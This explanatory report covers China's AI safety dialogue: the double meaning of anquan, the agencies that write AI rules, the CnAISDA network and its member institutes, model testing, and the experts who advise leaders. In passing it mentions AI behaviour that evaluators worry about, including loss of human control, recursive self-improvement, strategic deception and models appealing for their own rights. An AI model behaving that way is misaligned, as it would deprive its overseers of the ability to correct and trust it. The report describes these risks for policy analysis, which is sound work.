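# AI safety dialogue in China: institutes, expert advice to government and the World AI Conference forums

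## What AI safety means in Chinese policy and who makes that policy

A fairly small group of Chinese computer scientists, policy scholars and former officials believe that advanced AI could cause very large-scale harm, and they try to persuade the state to prepare for it. Their exchanges with one another, with officials and with foreign colleagues make up China's AI safety dialogue. They work through research institutes, government advisory posts and the committees that write technical standards, and every year they hold forums at the World AI Conference (WAIC), a government-backed event in Shanghai. They focus mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

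The Chinese state has an older and wider idea of AI safety, and several party and government bodies compete to write the rules. Observers disagree about how far experts have changed what those bodies do, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

### One word for safety and security

The word is *anquan* (安全), and it means both "safety" and "security". Matt Sheehan studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, warned that the word blurs the extreme risks that foreign researchers have in mind with a much broader set of official worries. Where the context does not settle the sense, he writes "safety/security". Official texts on AI use the word for at least five concerns:

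- content security: keeping what AI produces or spreads within the state's rules on prohibited and politically sensitive material;
- cybersecurity: protecting models, networks and data against intrusion;
- social stability: preventing unrest, an aim that content security largely serves;
- catastrophic misuse: stopping people from using AI for biological, chemical or large cyber attacks;
- loss of control (失控, *shikong*): AI systems acting outside human direction in ways people cannot correct.

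In an interview with Colville (2024), *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Sheehan said that party leaders who spoke of AI "safety" had mostly meant ideological security, political stability and content control. He had seen them use the term in a way closer to its Western sense only in the previous year or so.

"Controllable" (可控, *kekong*), which often appears next to *anquan* in official phrases, is equally ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 conference, pointed out that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An official who asks for controllable AI may therefore not be thinking about AI escaping human control. Sometimes a single sentence combines several senses. In October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over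 key tech*, the Commerce Ministry defended draft export curbs on AI as a way to strengthen the "security baseline", prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

Translation affects whether a Chinese policy appears to concern AI safety or AI security, as a clause from July 2024 shows. That month, the Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that takes place about every five years and sets economic and social policy. Its decision includes the clause 建立人工智能安全监管制度. The official English version, printed beside the Chinese in Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translated the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." Bloomberg (2024) reported that China would set up an "AI security supervision system".

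The official English suggests engineers testing models for dangerous behaviour, while Bloomberg's wording could equally suggest censors or counter-intelligence officers. The Chinese has no verb for "ensure". It places "AI", "*anquan*" and "supervision" before "system", without specifying what the supervisors should look for. "Oversight" is also milder than "supervision and regulation", which matters to companies wondering whether they will face new duties.

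It is not possible to choose between these versions on grammar alone, but the position of the clause helps. It appears in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief, and right after a call for stronger cybersecurity. Generative AI is covered in a separate section on cyberspace and public opinion. Sheehan was confident that the leaders did not mean AI-generated content, and *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that researches AI safety, likewise classed the clause with large public dangers. This rules out content security but does not establish that the Central Committee was thinking of rogue AI, since the official explainer published with the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and "norms of international relations".

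### Who decides

China has no single AI regulator. The party sets the direction, and ministries and agencies turn it into rules. Sheehan mapped this system in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026), but cautioned that outsiders understand its turf wars poorly and that parts of his map are informed speculation.

The Politburo, the group of senior party leaders under General Secretary Xi Jinping, is at the top. It sets priorities and leaves the drafting to others. The State Council, roughly China's cabinet, issues the major development plans: the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan and the 2025 AI+ initiative, which promotes the use of AI across the economy.

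The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) drafts and enforces most binding rules. It is both a party and a state body, and serves as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. The CAC was founded to control online content, and its rules reflect this. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC. It writes technical standards for AI and publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of risks. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control in the framework's second version.

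The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles AI in industry. It also co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them, often through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), its think tank and testing body. The Ministry of Science and Technology probably led the drafting of the 2017 plan, and its expert committee included human control over AI in its 2021 ethical norms. After a reorganisation in 2023, the ministry became the office of a new party commission on science and now mostly advises the leadership and funds large projects.

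The role of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, is the least clear. According to Sheehan, the leadership gave it the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries after ChatGPT appeared and the gap with the United States alarmed Beijing, but this was never announced, and it is unclear how well the coordination works. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, describes the CAC as the central coordinator and mentions the NDRC only for AI infrastructure. Sheehan may be describing how the government balances growth against control, and the guide how it enforces rules. The agencies often act together. In May 2026, the CAC, NDRC and MIIT jointly issued opinions on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, according to Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for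 agent regulation* (2026).

Other bodies have smaller roles. The Ministry of Public Security pursues AI-enabled crime. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called in September 2026 for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to control AI risks. Because he heads an intelligence service, he probably meant threats to the state first. CnAISDA, the network of institutions that China presented in 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is not formally part of the government.

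### What an official text can compel

Chinese texts on AI safety range from Central Committee decisions to statements that professors sign at conferences, and foreign commentators sometimes quote them as if they all had the same authority. The table ranks them by political weight.

| Kind of text | Example | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Third Plenum decision, 2024 | Party and state bodies must pursue the priority; companies have no direct duty |
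| Leader's speech | Xi's 2018 call for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI | Officials must follow its direction; no legal force |
| Law | Cybersecurity Law, with its 2025 amendment | Binds state bodies, companies and individuals |
| Departmental rule | Generative AI measures, 2023 | Companies must meet specific duties, some of them before launch |
| Technical standard | Standard for labelling AI-generated content, 2025 | Binding if mandatory (GB); a benchmark if recommended (GB/T) |
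| Think-tank report | AI Security White Paper, translated in 2019 | Nothing |
| Conference statement | Scientists' joint statement on red lines, Beijing, 2024 | Nothing |

The Third Plenum decision carries far more political weight than a departmental rule, but it imposes no requirements that a company could breach. Bit Wise described it as a list of high-level priorities without specific targets. A departmental rule can keep a chatbot off the market. A party decision takes effect when an agency acts on it. In August 2024, the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, explained to the state news agency Xinhua what the plenum meant for his field. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he called for building up domestic models, guiding their use, and holding the "safety/security bottom lines" by developing standards.

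Xi's statements carry great authority but settle few details. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found no sign that Xi had micromanaged the AI rules as he had the zero-COVID policy. State media had not described him as directing them, and many provisions originated with think tanks and academics. In Sheehan's account, Xi sets the overall direction, and no agency will contradict his expressed wishes. Outsiders know his remarks at the Politburo's study sessions, where experts brief the leaders, only from readouts, the summaries that the authorities publish afterwards. Analysts therefore compare readouts phrase by phrase. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, for instance, treated a mention of risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response as notable because the 2018 session and the 2024 plenum had produced nothing so specific. Such comparisons are reasonable,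 but a new phrase is evidence of what top leaders are paying attention to and places no obligation on developers.

China has no general AI law. The National People's Congress, the legislature, put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but The Legal 500 found no official draft, only scholars' proposals without legal effect. The 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that requires the state to support innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision, but it places no detailed obligations on companies. Recommended standards are not legally enforceable, but regulators and companies use them to judge whether a product complies.

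Think tank reports matter as a source of ideas, and their translations can mislead too. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of the white paper in the table uses the word "security". But the paper's discussion of people's fears about AI starts with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and goes on to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and an English-speaking reader would call those fears safety concerns.

### The rules of 2021 to 2023

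The CAC's first three sets of binding AI rules show what *anquan* meant to the regulator before frontier risks became a topic in Beijing.

The first, issued on the last day of 2021, covers recommendation algorithms, the software that selects what people see in news feeds and video apps. Sheehan traced the official term to a 2017 party campaign against ByteDance, whose apps let algorithms fill users' feeds. The party saw its power to set the public agenda slipping. Under the rules, providers must "uphold mainstream value orientations", and platforms must manually adjust lists of trending topics to match government priorities. The drafters added protections for workers after journalists and academics documented the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for food-delivery riders. They also added limits on price discrimination and a right to switch recommendations off.

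The same rules created the algorithm registry, a government database in which developers must describe how they train and deploy an algorithm and file an "algorithm security self-assessment", where "security" is again *anquan*. The requirement applies to algorithms with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", so it depends on a system's influence over the public, not on how capable or dangerous the system might be in other respects.

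The CAC then finalised the rules on deep synthesis in November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. "Deep synthesis" covers synthetic text, images, audio and video, and the technology company Tencent had promoted the term as a blander substitute for "deepfakes". Providers must label material that might mislead the public, register users under their real names and file with the registry. The content must also "adhere to the correct political direction".

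Officials judged that rules written for deepfakes were inadequate for chatbots, and in April 2023 the CAC published strict draft measures on generative AI. Providers would have had to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data scraped from millions of websites, and to ensure that model output was "true and accurate". No developer knew how to ensure accurate output, because language models can generate false statements. The draft also required output to embody "Core Socialist Values".

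Sheehan put information control first among the motives for these rules, but argued that the scholars and officials involved were also grappling in earnest with AI's social effects. The clauses on delivery riders support this. The safety/security evaluations in the early rules served mainly to stop politically sensitive content, and Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, read the generative AI measures in the same way.

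The final measures of July 2023 were much softer than the draft. They gave development and safety/security equal emphasis, as Singer and colleagues noted, and exempted research that does not reach the public. The economy explains much of the change. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022, after which the party relaxed its control to revive growth. Sheehan told Colville that other parts of the bureaucracy had objected, arguing that China could not sacrifice its AI industry to censor language models.

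The CAC kept close control over generative AI despite the softer wording. Entrepreneurs at the World AI Conference in July 2024 told Sheehan that officials were constantly testing models and changing, from week to week or even day to day, what counted as unacceptable content. He had expected to hear that the regulator had relaxed. In March 2025 the authorities released standards for testing generative AI. The standards list 31 risks, with violations of core socialist values at the top, according to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and propaganda. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month. One set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

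The China Media Project cites these standards to dispute Sheehan's view that Chinese and foreign ideas of AI safety are drawing closer. The standards cover what companies need to do to get a chatbot approved by the CAC, while Sheehan relies heavily on a different text, a Central Committee decision that lists AI among public dangers such as epidemics and industrial accidents. Both texts use the word *anquan*, but so far only the standards include a pass-or-fail test for companies.

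## The institutes that work on AI safety

The Cyberspace Administration tests chatbots for forbidden content, but a small number of laboratories, university institutes and think tanks in Beijing and Shanghai do most of the work on catastrophic risk, such as checking whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon. Since February 2025, eight organisations have dealt with foreign counterparts under a shared name, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). China presents it as its AI safety institute (AISI), the usual term for a government-backed body that studies, tests or helps to govern the risks of advanced AI. The association has little in common with the British institute that served as the model for such bodies, and its members matter more than the association itself.

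### Rival bids and a launch in Paris

Britain and the United States announced the first two AISIs in November 2023, during a summit at Bletchley Park in England that a Chinese delegation also attended. Other governments followed, and the institutes began to form an international network. China had no institute and was not among the network's ten members when it first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, although individual Chinese experts joined some sessions, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

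By then several groups in China wanted to serve as the country's AI safety institute (AISI). In June 2024, Chinese panellists at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute, welcomed the idea of a Chinese AISI in response to remarks by Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT. Singer and colleagues treat this exchange as the first sign that China might found one. Over the next few months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's AISI.

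Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was involved in three of these ventures. In June he announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". In September, at the United Nations, he showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", roughly the equivalent of an AISI. He also became the head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which opened the same month. The name on his slide is a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA used five months later. DigiChina found that a website with that Chinese name, listing no people or member organisations, had existed since at least September 2024. In late October and early November, policy experts in Beijing were still saying that China had announced no counterpart to an AISI. Zeng, or somebody close to him, probably publicised a proposal before the government had agreed to it.

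The delay puzzled foreign observers. In February 2025 DigiChina could only list possible causes: friction in the bureaucracy, foreign organisers who preferred to leave China out, or officials who feared announcing an institute and then receiving no invitation. Sheehan gave a fuller account in 2026, based partly on what people had told him. While the Biden administration was preparing the San Francisco meeting, foreign contacts told the Chinese side that nobody would consider inviting China unless it had an AISI. Chinese experts who cared about safety began pushing the government to create one. Through the late summer and autumn, parts of the bureaucracy competed for control of the new body, then settled on an association of existing organisations.

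Some of this is hearsay, but it fits the dates and helps explain why the body was set up as an association, which spared the government from choosing between Beijing and Shanghai or between ministries. The association came too late for its immediate purpose. The San Francisco meeting had passed, and by June 2025 the Trump administration had dropped "safety" from the American institute's name, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

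CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), chaired the event. He told the audience that the association was China's equivalent of an AISI and would represent the country in dealings with other AISIs, according to I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

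CnAISDA's members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). CCID is a surprising member because it has little connection to AI. Like CAICT, it sits under MIIT, the industry ministry, but it mostly serves industry, for instance by coordinating more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or speak for industrial development among members who worry about risk. Neither Beijing-AISI nor a similarly named institute in Shanghai is a member, but Zeng, who works at the Institute of Automation, is among the experts listed on CnAISDA's website.

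### Six proposals and a name in two orders

At the Paris event CnAISDA circulated an initiative in English and Chinese. It contains six proposals:

1. a global framework for AI safety with the United Nations at its centre and an active role for national AISIs, so that the world can keep track of the most advanced systems and curb the spread and operation of dangerous models;
2. joint action against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised crime;
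3. scientific consensus on risks and on red lines (limits that AI systems must not cross), early warning about systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, and more investment in safety research;
4. exchange of information on standards, regulation and research among scientific institutions, companies and governments;
5. cooperation on technical safeguards, including international research networks and expert panels to identify and assess risks;
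6. help for developing countries in building their own capacity for AI safety.

Singer and colleagues reprint both versions. Catastrophic and existential risks appear in the Chinese as well as the English, so the drafters did not add them only for readers of English. But the English version of the third proposal mentions "early warning thresholds", while the Chinese, 进行预警, means giving early warning. A threshold is a level fixed in advance that a tester can establish a model has crossed, while an early warning need not rest on any measurement. The English version of the second proposal also includes "the manipulation of public opinion", where the Chinese mentions only making and spreading false information.

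All six proposals concern what countries and institutions should do together. None gives CnAISDA a task inside China or places a duty on a Chinese developer. The first could even cause trouble for Chinese companies, because many of them release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Any scheme to curb the spread of dangerous models would affect such releases first. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who announced CnAISDA in the *South China Morning Post*, defended open models in the same article. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse but argued that their openness helps people find problems.

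The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name puts development first (发展与安全). Singer and colleagues suspect this was deliberate, with safety first for foreigners and development first at home. They may be right, but the people involved did not apply the distinction very carefully. I-AIIG's report on the Paris event has "Development and Safety" in its headline and "Safety and Development" in its last paragraph. Naming both goals is orthodox, since, as DigiChina pointed out, the balance between security and development is one of Xi's core messages. "Association" is a loose translation of 网络, which means "network". "Network" is closer to what the founders built, and Fu used it in her article. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have chosen "Association" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

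### Government backing without a budget

Fu wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support" but did not say which part of the government supported it. Singer and colleagues guessed that it might be the NDRC, the economic planning agency, and later evidence supports their guess. They reported in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that an NDRC official had publicly confirmed the government's backing. In 2026 Sheehan wrote that he and others had heard that CnAISDA came under the NDRC. If so, the association is closer to the officials who plan AI's growth than to the CAC.

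Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is a research organisation inside a government department. In 2025 Singer and colleagues put its budget at £50 million a year and its full-time staff at more than 100. They found no separate staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA. Its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English.

The gap has since widened. The AI Security Institute now reports funding of £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations teams, and tests leading models before companies release them. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Britain is an extreme case, though. Mint's *AI oversight* calls the institute the best-funded agency of its kind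 in the world and puts the budget of its American equivalent at $10 million a year.

CnAISDA shows no sign of catching up. Later in 2025, the Carnegie researchers wrote in AI Frontiers that they had again found no dedicated staff, no budget and no Chinese-language website. In July 2026 its organisers described it as a "collaborative network" with the same eight founders (Institute for AI International Governance, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”*, 2026). They said it would continue its work on evaluation research, the promotion of standards and international dialogue, but did not mention staff, money or any authority to test models. It may have acquired a small secretariat without announcing it, but it could hardly have taken on testing duties in secret, since developers would have to know about them.

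Most of its visible work is hosting events. In 2025 it held the World AI Conference's first plenary on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Meanwhile, government agencies have given new testing work to other bodies. In May 2026 CNCERT, the national cyber emergency team, announced an initiative, guided by the CAC and other agencies, to test the cybersecurity of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026).

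CnAISDA could also lose its diplomatic role. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, predicted that a new world AI organisation would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. China and 28 other countries founded that body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai in July 2026. So far it has not replaced CnAISDA, which I-AIIG still presented that month as China's representative to foreign safety institutes. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Alvin Wang Graylin, an analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, described WAICO as an initiative for infrastructure and capacity in developing countries, which is different work from comparing test methods with the British.

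### What each body does

Before CnAISDA existed, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, looked for Chinese organisations that already did the work of an AI safety institute. Its *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* identified five: CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI, I-AIIG and TC260, the standards committee under the CAC. The first three joined CnAISDA, and I-AIIG takes part through Tsinghua. TC260 is not a member, although its work feeds into binding rules more directly than that of the other four.

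It is easier to find out who backs these bodies than how much they spend.

| Body | Backing | Main work on safety | Hold over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed laboratory | OpenCompass test platform, AI45 research, a risk management framework | No known legal power |
| Beijing-AISI | Serves the city of Beijing | ForesightSafety Bench, risk categories, audit tools | No known legal power |
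| CAICT | Part of MIIT | Fangsheng test platform, standards | Influence through an industry alliance; companies sign up for tests |
| BAAI | Government-backed laboratory | Safety forums, dialogues between scientists, some technical research | No known legal power |
| I-AIIG | Tsinghua University | Policy research, work on evaluation standards | None; it gives advice |
| Center for International Security and Strategy | Tsinghua University | Dialogues with foreign think tanks on AI and national security | None |
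| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute in Shanghai | Co-organised CnAISDA's launch | No known legal power |
| Concordia AI | Not a state body | Risk monitoring, reports, a yearly forum | None; it publishes its findings |

**Shanghai AI Laboratory** trains large models, including the InternLM family of language models. Safety was not its stated purpose when IAPS surveyed it, but it had already produced some of the Chinese work most relevant to safety. Its OpenCompass platform now runs open and proprietary models through hundreds of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. The laboratory also produced SALAD-Bench, which checks whether a model will produce toxic content, help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, or manipulate people. Its AI45 programme covers interpretability (working out what goes on inside models) and the safety of robots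 and of AI used in science.

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI and an analysis, based on that framework, of Chinese and foreign models. They used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese evaluators had until then done little work on dangers such as strategic deception by AI systems.

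**CAICT** tests models for both political and catastrophic concerns. IAPS found that CAICT's Fangsheng platform scored models on gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality", and apparently checked whether they appealed for their own rights. A CAICT report on the platform prominently cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fear that AI could take over from humanity. CAICT's authority over companies is mostly informal. It has a leading role in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which brings together the main developers, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how it invites companies to register for its assessments. CAICT does not seem to regard loss of control as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report by "a major state-affiliated think tank", almost certainly CAICT, that ranked the danger as a medium-to-low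 priority because it was unlikely in the near term.

Singer and colleagues see **Beijing-AISI** as roughly a city-level version of a national AISI. The Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University describes it as serving Beijing while sharing its work with other provinces and cities. Its ForesightSafety Bench covers AI agents that act on their own, AI in science, robots, and catastrophic and existential risks. When the agent software OpenClaw alarmed Chinese cybersecurity authorities in 2026, the institute released a security audit tool, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Beijing-AISI's dean, Zeng, also co-leads the AI safety programme of the World Internet Conference (2026), which the CAC hosts.

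**BAAI** also develops advanced AI. Some of its senior figures have voiced concern about extreme risks, but IAPS judged that its main contribution was bringing people together. It has held safety forums at its yearly conference and helps run the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior Chinese and Western scientists issue joint warnings. This work has become harder since March 2025, when the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfer. The listing makes American organisations wary, although it does not forbid conversation.

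At **Tsinghua University**, Xue's I-AIIG studies AI policy, makes recommendations on Chinese rules and organises an international forum on AI governance. Fu's Center for International Security and Strategy has held long-running talks with American think tanks about AI and national security. Tsinghua does most of its technical testing in the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao directs.

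The **Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute** has the lowest profile of the group. It organised the Paris launch with I-AIIG, but IAPS did not list it among the most promising counterparts to foreign AISIs. **Concordia AI** is not a founding member of CnAISDA and has no official role that would oblige companies to answer it. It works by publishing, including a regular report on the state of AI safety in China and a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, the second version of which it launched in July 2026.

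### Does Shanghai test while Beijing thinks?

In his contribution to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Paul Triolo, another analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, argued that China was building a network of specialised institutions. He thought foreign observers had been asking the wrong question for about two years when they looked for a single AI safety institute. In his account, institutions in Shanghai were building the capacity to test frontier models, while those in Beijing were working out which risks to test for and how national and international rules should deal with them.

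Triolo's evidence for Shanghai was mainly a talk by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou treated safety as an engineering problem. He described a single process that tests a model's abilities, safety, tool use and behaviour as an agent, and repeats the tests as the model develops. For Beijing, Triolo pointed to Zeng's risk categories and to I-AIIG's work on evaluation standards, cross-border cooperation and "maturity models", which grade how well an organisation manages safety. He thought the arrangement was typical of China, which also spreads responsibility for semiconductors and biotechnology across overlapping institutions.

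Zhou's laboratory and Zeng's institute do differ, but the same contrast does not hold between the two cities. The roles were nearly reversed at a closed workshop that CnAISDA held on 18 July 2026, during the same conference. According to I-AIIG, Yao presented Tsinghua's progress on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation, and his deputy Xu Wei also spoke about benchmarking. A researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory gave the talk on a maturity model for AI safety.

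Other evidence supports this. The laboratory's 2025 risk framework was an attempt to define which dangers matter, and its partner, Concordia AI, is in Beijing. CAICT also runs its tests from Beijing. In March 2026 another testing body opened in the capital, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026). ForesightSafety Bench, which Triolo cites as an example of Beijing's conceptual work, is itself a benchmark.

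The overlap could also be a result of rivalry. In 2024 groups in both cities were competing for the same role while parts of the bureaucracy fought over who would control it, and the government ended the contest without naming a winner. Institutions that emerge from such a contest will each keep some of every function. In a true division of labour, one body would rely on another, for example if Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models against Zeng's categories and the CAC acted on the results. Triolo gives no example of this, and he regards combining the two cities' strengths into a trusted national evaluator as work still to be done.

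### Independence and legal authority

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a good tester partly because it builds models, and people who train large models learn on the job what testing requires. Triolo explains that, besides a chat window, evaluators need computing infrastructure, saved versions of a model from different stages of training, and data on its internal activity. They must also notice when test questions have leaked into the training data, which can make a model's score misleadingly high.

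It also has a stake in the results. The laboratory develops frontier models, has government support, operates commercially and might evaluate its competitors. A company that gave it an unreleased model would be showing trade secrets to a rival. Even honest staff could prefer tests that suit their own methods. Zhou also chairs TC260's working group on AI, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), so he directs a developer, oversees an evaluator and leads the drafting of standards for the whole industry. The working group has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which presumably limits what a chair can push through.

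Triolo does not allege that the laboratory has ever skewed a result. OpenCompass makes comparisons reproducible, and because so many Chinese models are open-weight, outsiders can often rerun the tests, but only after release. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's parameters, the company cannot withdraw it as it could a model that runs only on its own servers. A test that finds a dangerous ability in an open-weight model after release therefore comes too late to contain it, which makes access before release especially important in China.

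BAAI also develops models. CAICT does not compete with the companies it tests, but it belongs to the ministry that promotes their industry, and it helps lead the companies' alliance. Beijing-AISI seems freer of commercial interests, but CnAISDA's founders left it out. None of CnAISDA's eight members is independent of the state, since all are under its supervision, as DigiChina noted.

Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory has legal authority to demand proprietary models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. The other institutes do not seem to have more power. Developers can also give access voluntarily. Britain's AI Security Institute describes its early access as part of close collaboration with AI companies. Chinese developers could offer their institutes the same, but Triolo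 mentions no company that has done so.

The CAC already has the authority that the institutes lack. Its main concern has been content, but Sheehan reports that over the past two years or so it has begun to address cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of AI agents. TC260's working group under Zhou is turning the risks listed in the AI Safety Governance Framework into technical standards, and at its first meeting it took up two projects for mandatory standards. If a mandatory standard covered dangerous capabilities, Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT could do the testing without having to rely, as they do now, on goodwill. The developers Graylin met in Shanghai in 2026 generally treated safety as a matter of complying with government rules.

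## How researchers reach officials

None of the institutes can give developers orders, so their experts have to persuade people who can. They lecture to leaders, sit on committees, draft laws that the government doesn't have to adopt and write reports that may never be made public. Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main channel for policy ideas in China, supplying technical knowledge and news from abroad and often advising senior party figures. The party and government also influence academics, since university presidents are generally party officials and research priorities follow national ones.

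Sheehan's 2023 study of China's first AI rules remains the best guide to how scholars' ideas get into law. He describes a funnel in which scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue over a problem, and the bureaucracy at the narrow end takes what it can use. The protections for delivery riders in the 2021 algorithm rules came about this way, and much of the argument took place in public. Experts on catastrophic risk have a harder case to make because they can't point to existing victims, such as injured riders. They also do much of their persuading in private.

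### Lectures to the Politburo

Experts reach their most senior audience at the Politburo's collective study sessions, where a guest lecturer briefs the 24 members and Xi gives a speech. The choice of subject shows the rest of the system what the leadership cares about. Only two sessions, in 2018 and 2025, have dealt specifically with AI.

Gao Wen, a computer scientist who sits on several high-level advisory bodies for science and technology, led the 2018 session. He has also written and lectured about catastrophic risks from AI. Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, took this as an early sign that some of China's most influential scientists were thinking about such risks, but added that it was at first unclear whether their concerns were reaching government.

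Zheng Nanning gave the lecture on 25 April 2025, according to Concordia AI. Zheng was president of Xi'an Jiaotong University from 2003 to 2014 and a delegate to three party congresses. He works on computer vision, pattern recognition and computing architectures, and had rarely spoken in public about large models. Concordia AI concluded that the leadership was interested in AI broadly, not only in the general-purpose systems that worry safety researchers.

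Three months later, at the World AI Conference, Zheng warned that people could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Concordia AI counted the warning among the main news of the event. Outsiders cannot check whether he told the Politburo the same thing in April. The fullest public account of that session, as DigiChina pointed out, is a Xinhua report, which conveys Xi's remarks but not the substance of the lecture. Xi may even have influenced Zheng, rather than the reverse. Xi had spoken in April of "unprecedented risks and challenges", and a professor may find it easier to discuss extreme dangers after the general secretary has acknowledged that AI poses dangers.

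In January 2026 the Politburo held a session on future technologies in general. DigiChina reports that Xi warned there about loss of control, though not specifically about AI. Because the subject was so broad, the lecturer may not have been an AI specialist.

### Four advisers

Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi all helped to build CnAISDA and have warned about AI's dangers, but their access to officials differs.

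Yao's access to officials comes from his prestige. He is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and in 2024 Xi praised his scientific work in a public letter. He also has a way to reach companies, because people from the Yao Class, his institute's undergraduate programme at Tsinghua, have worked at some of China's leading AI start-ups. He is among the most outspoken Chinese scientists on AI safety and a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose statements warn of existential risk. Xi's letter is good evidence of Yao's standing, but not that Xi endorses those warnings.

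Xue, a policy scholar, is the closest of the four to domestic policymaking. Singer and colleagues call him an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Such an adviser can put an argument to the cabinet without going through a ministry, but the advice normally stays private. Xue also chaired an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology. In 2024 he co-authored an article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

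Fu was one of the highest-ranking women in the history of the foreign ministry. In 2019 she led work on a set of AI principles that included safety and controllability. She publicly announced the association CnAISDA, but her name does not appear on its website. Former colleagues in diplomacy presumably still listen to her, but her record shows much weaker ties to the agencies that write rules for developers.

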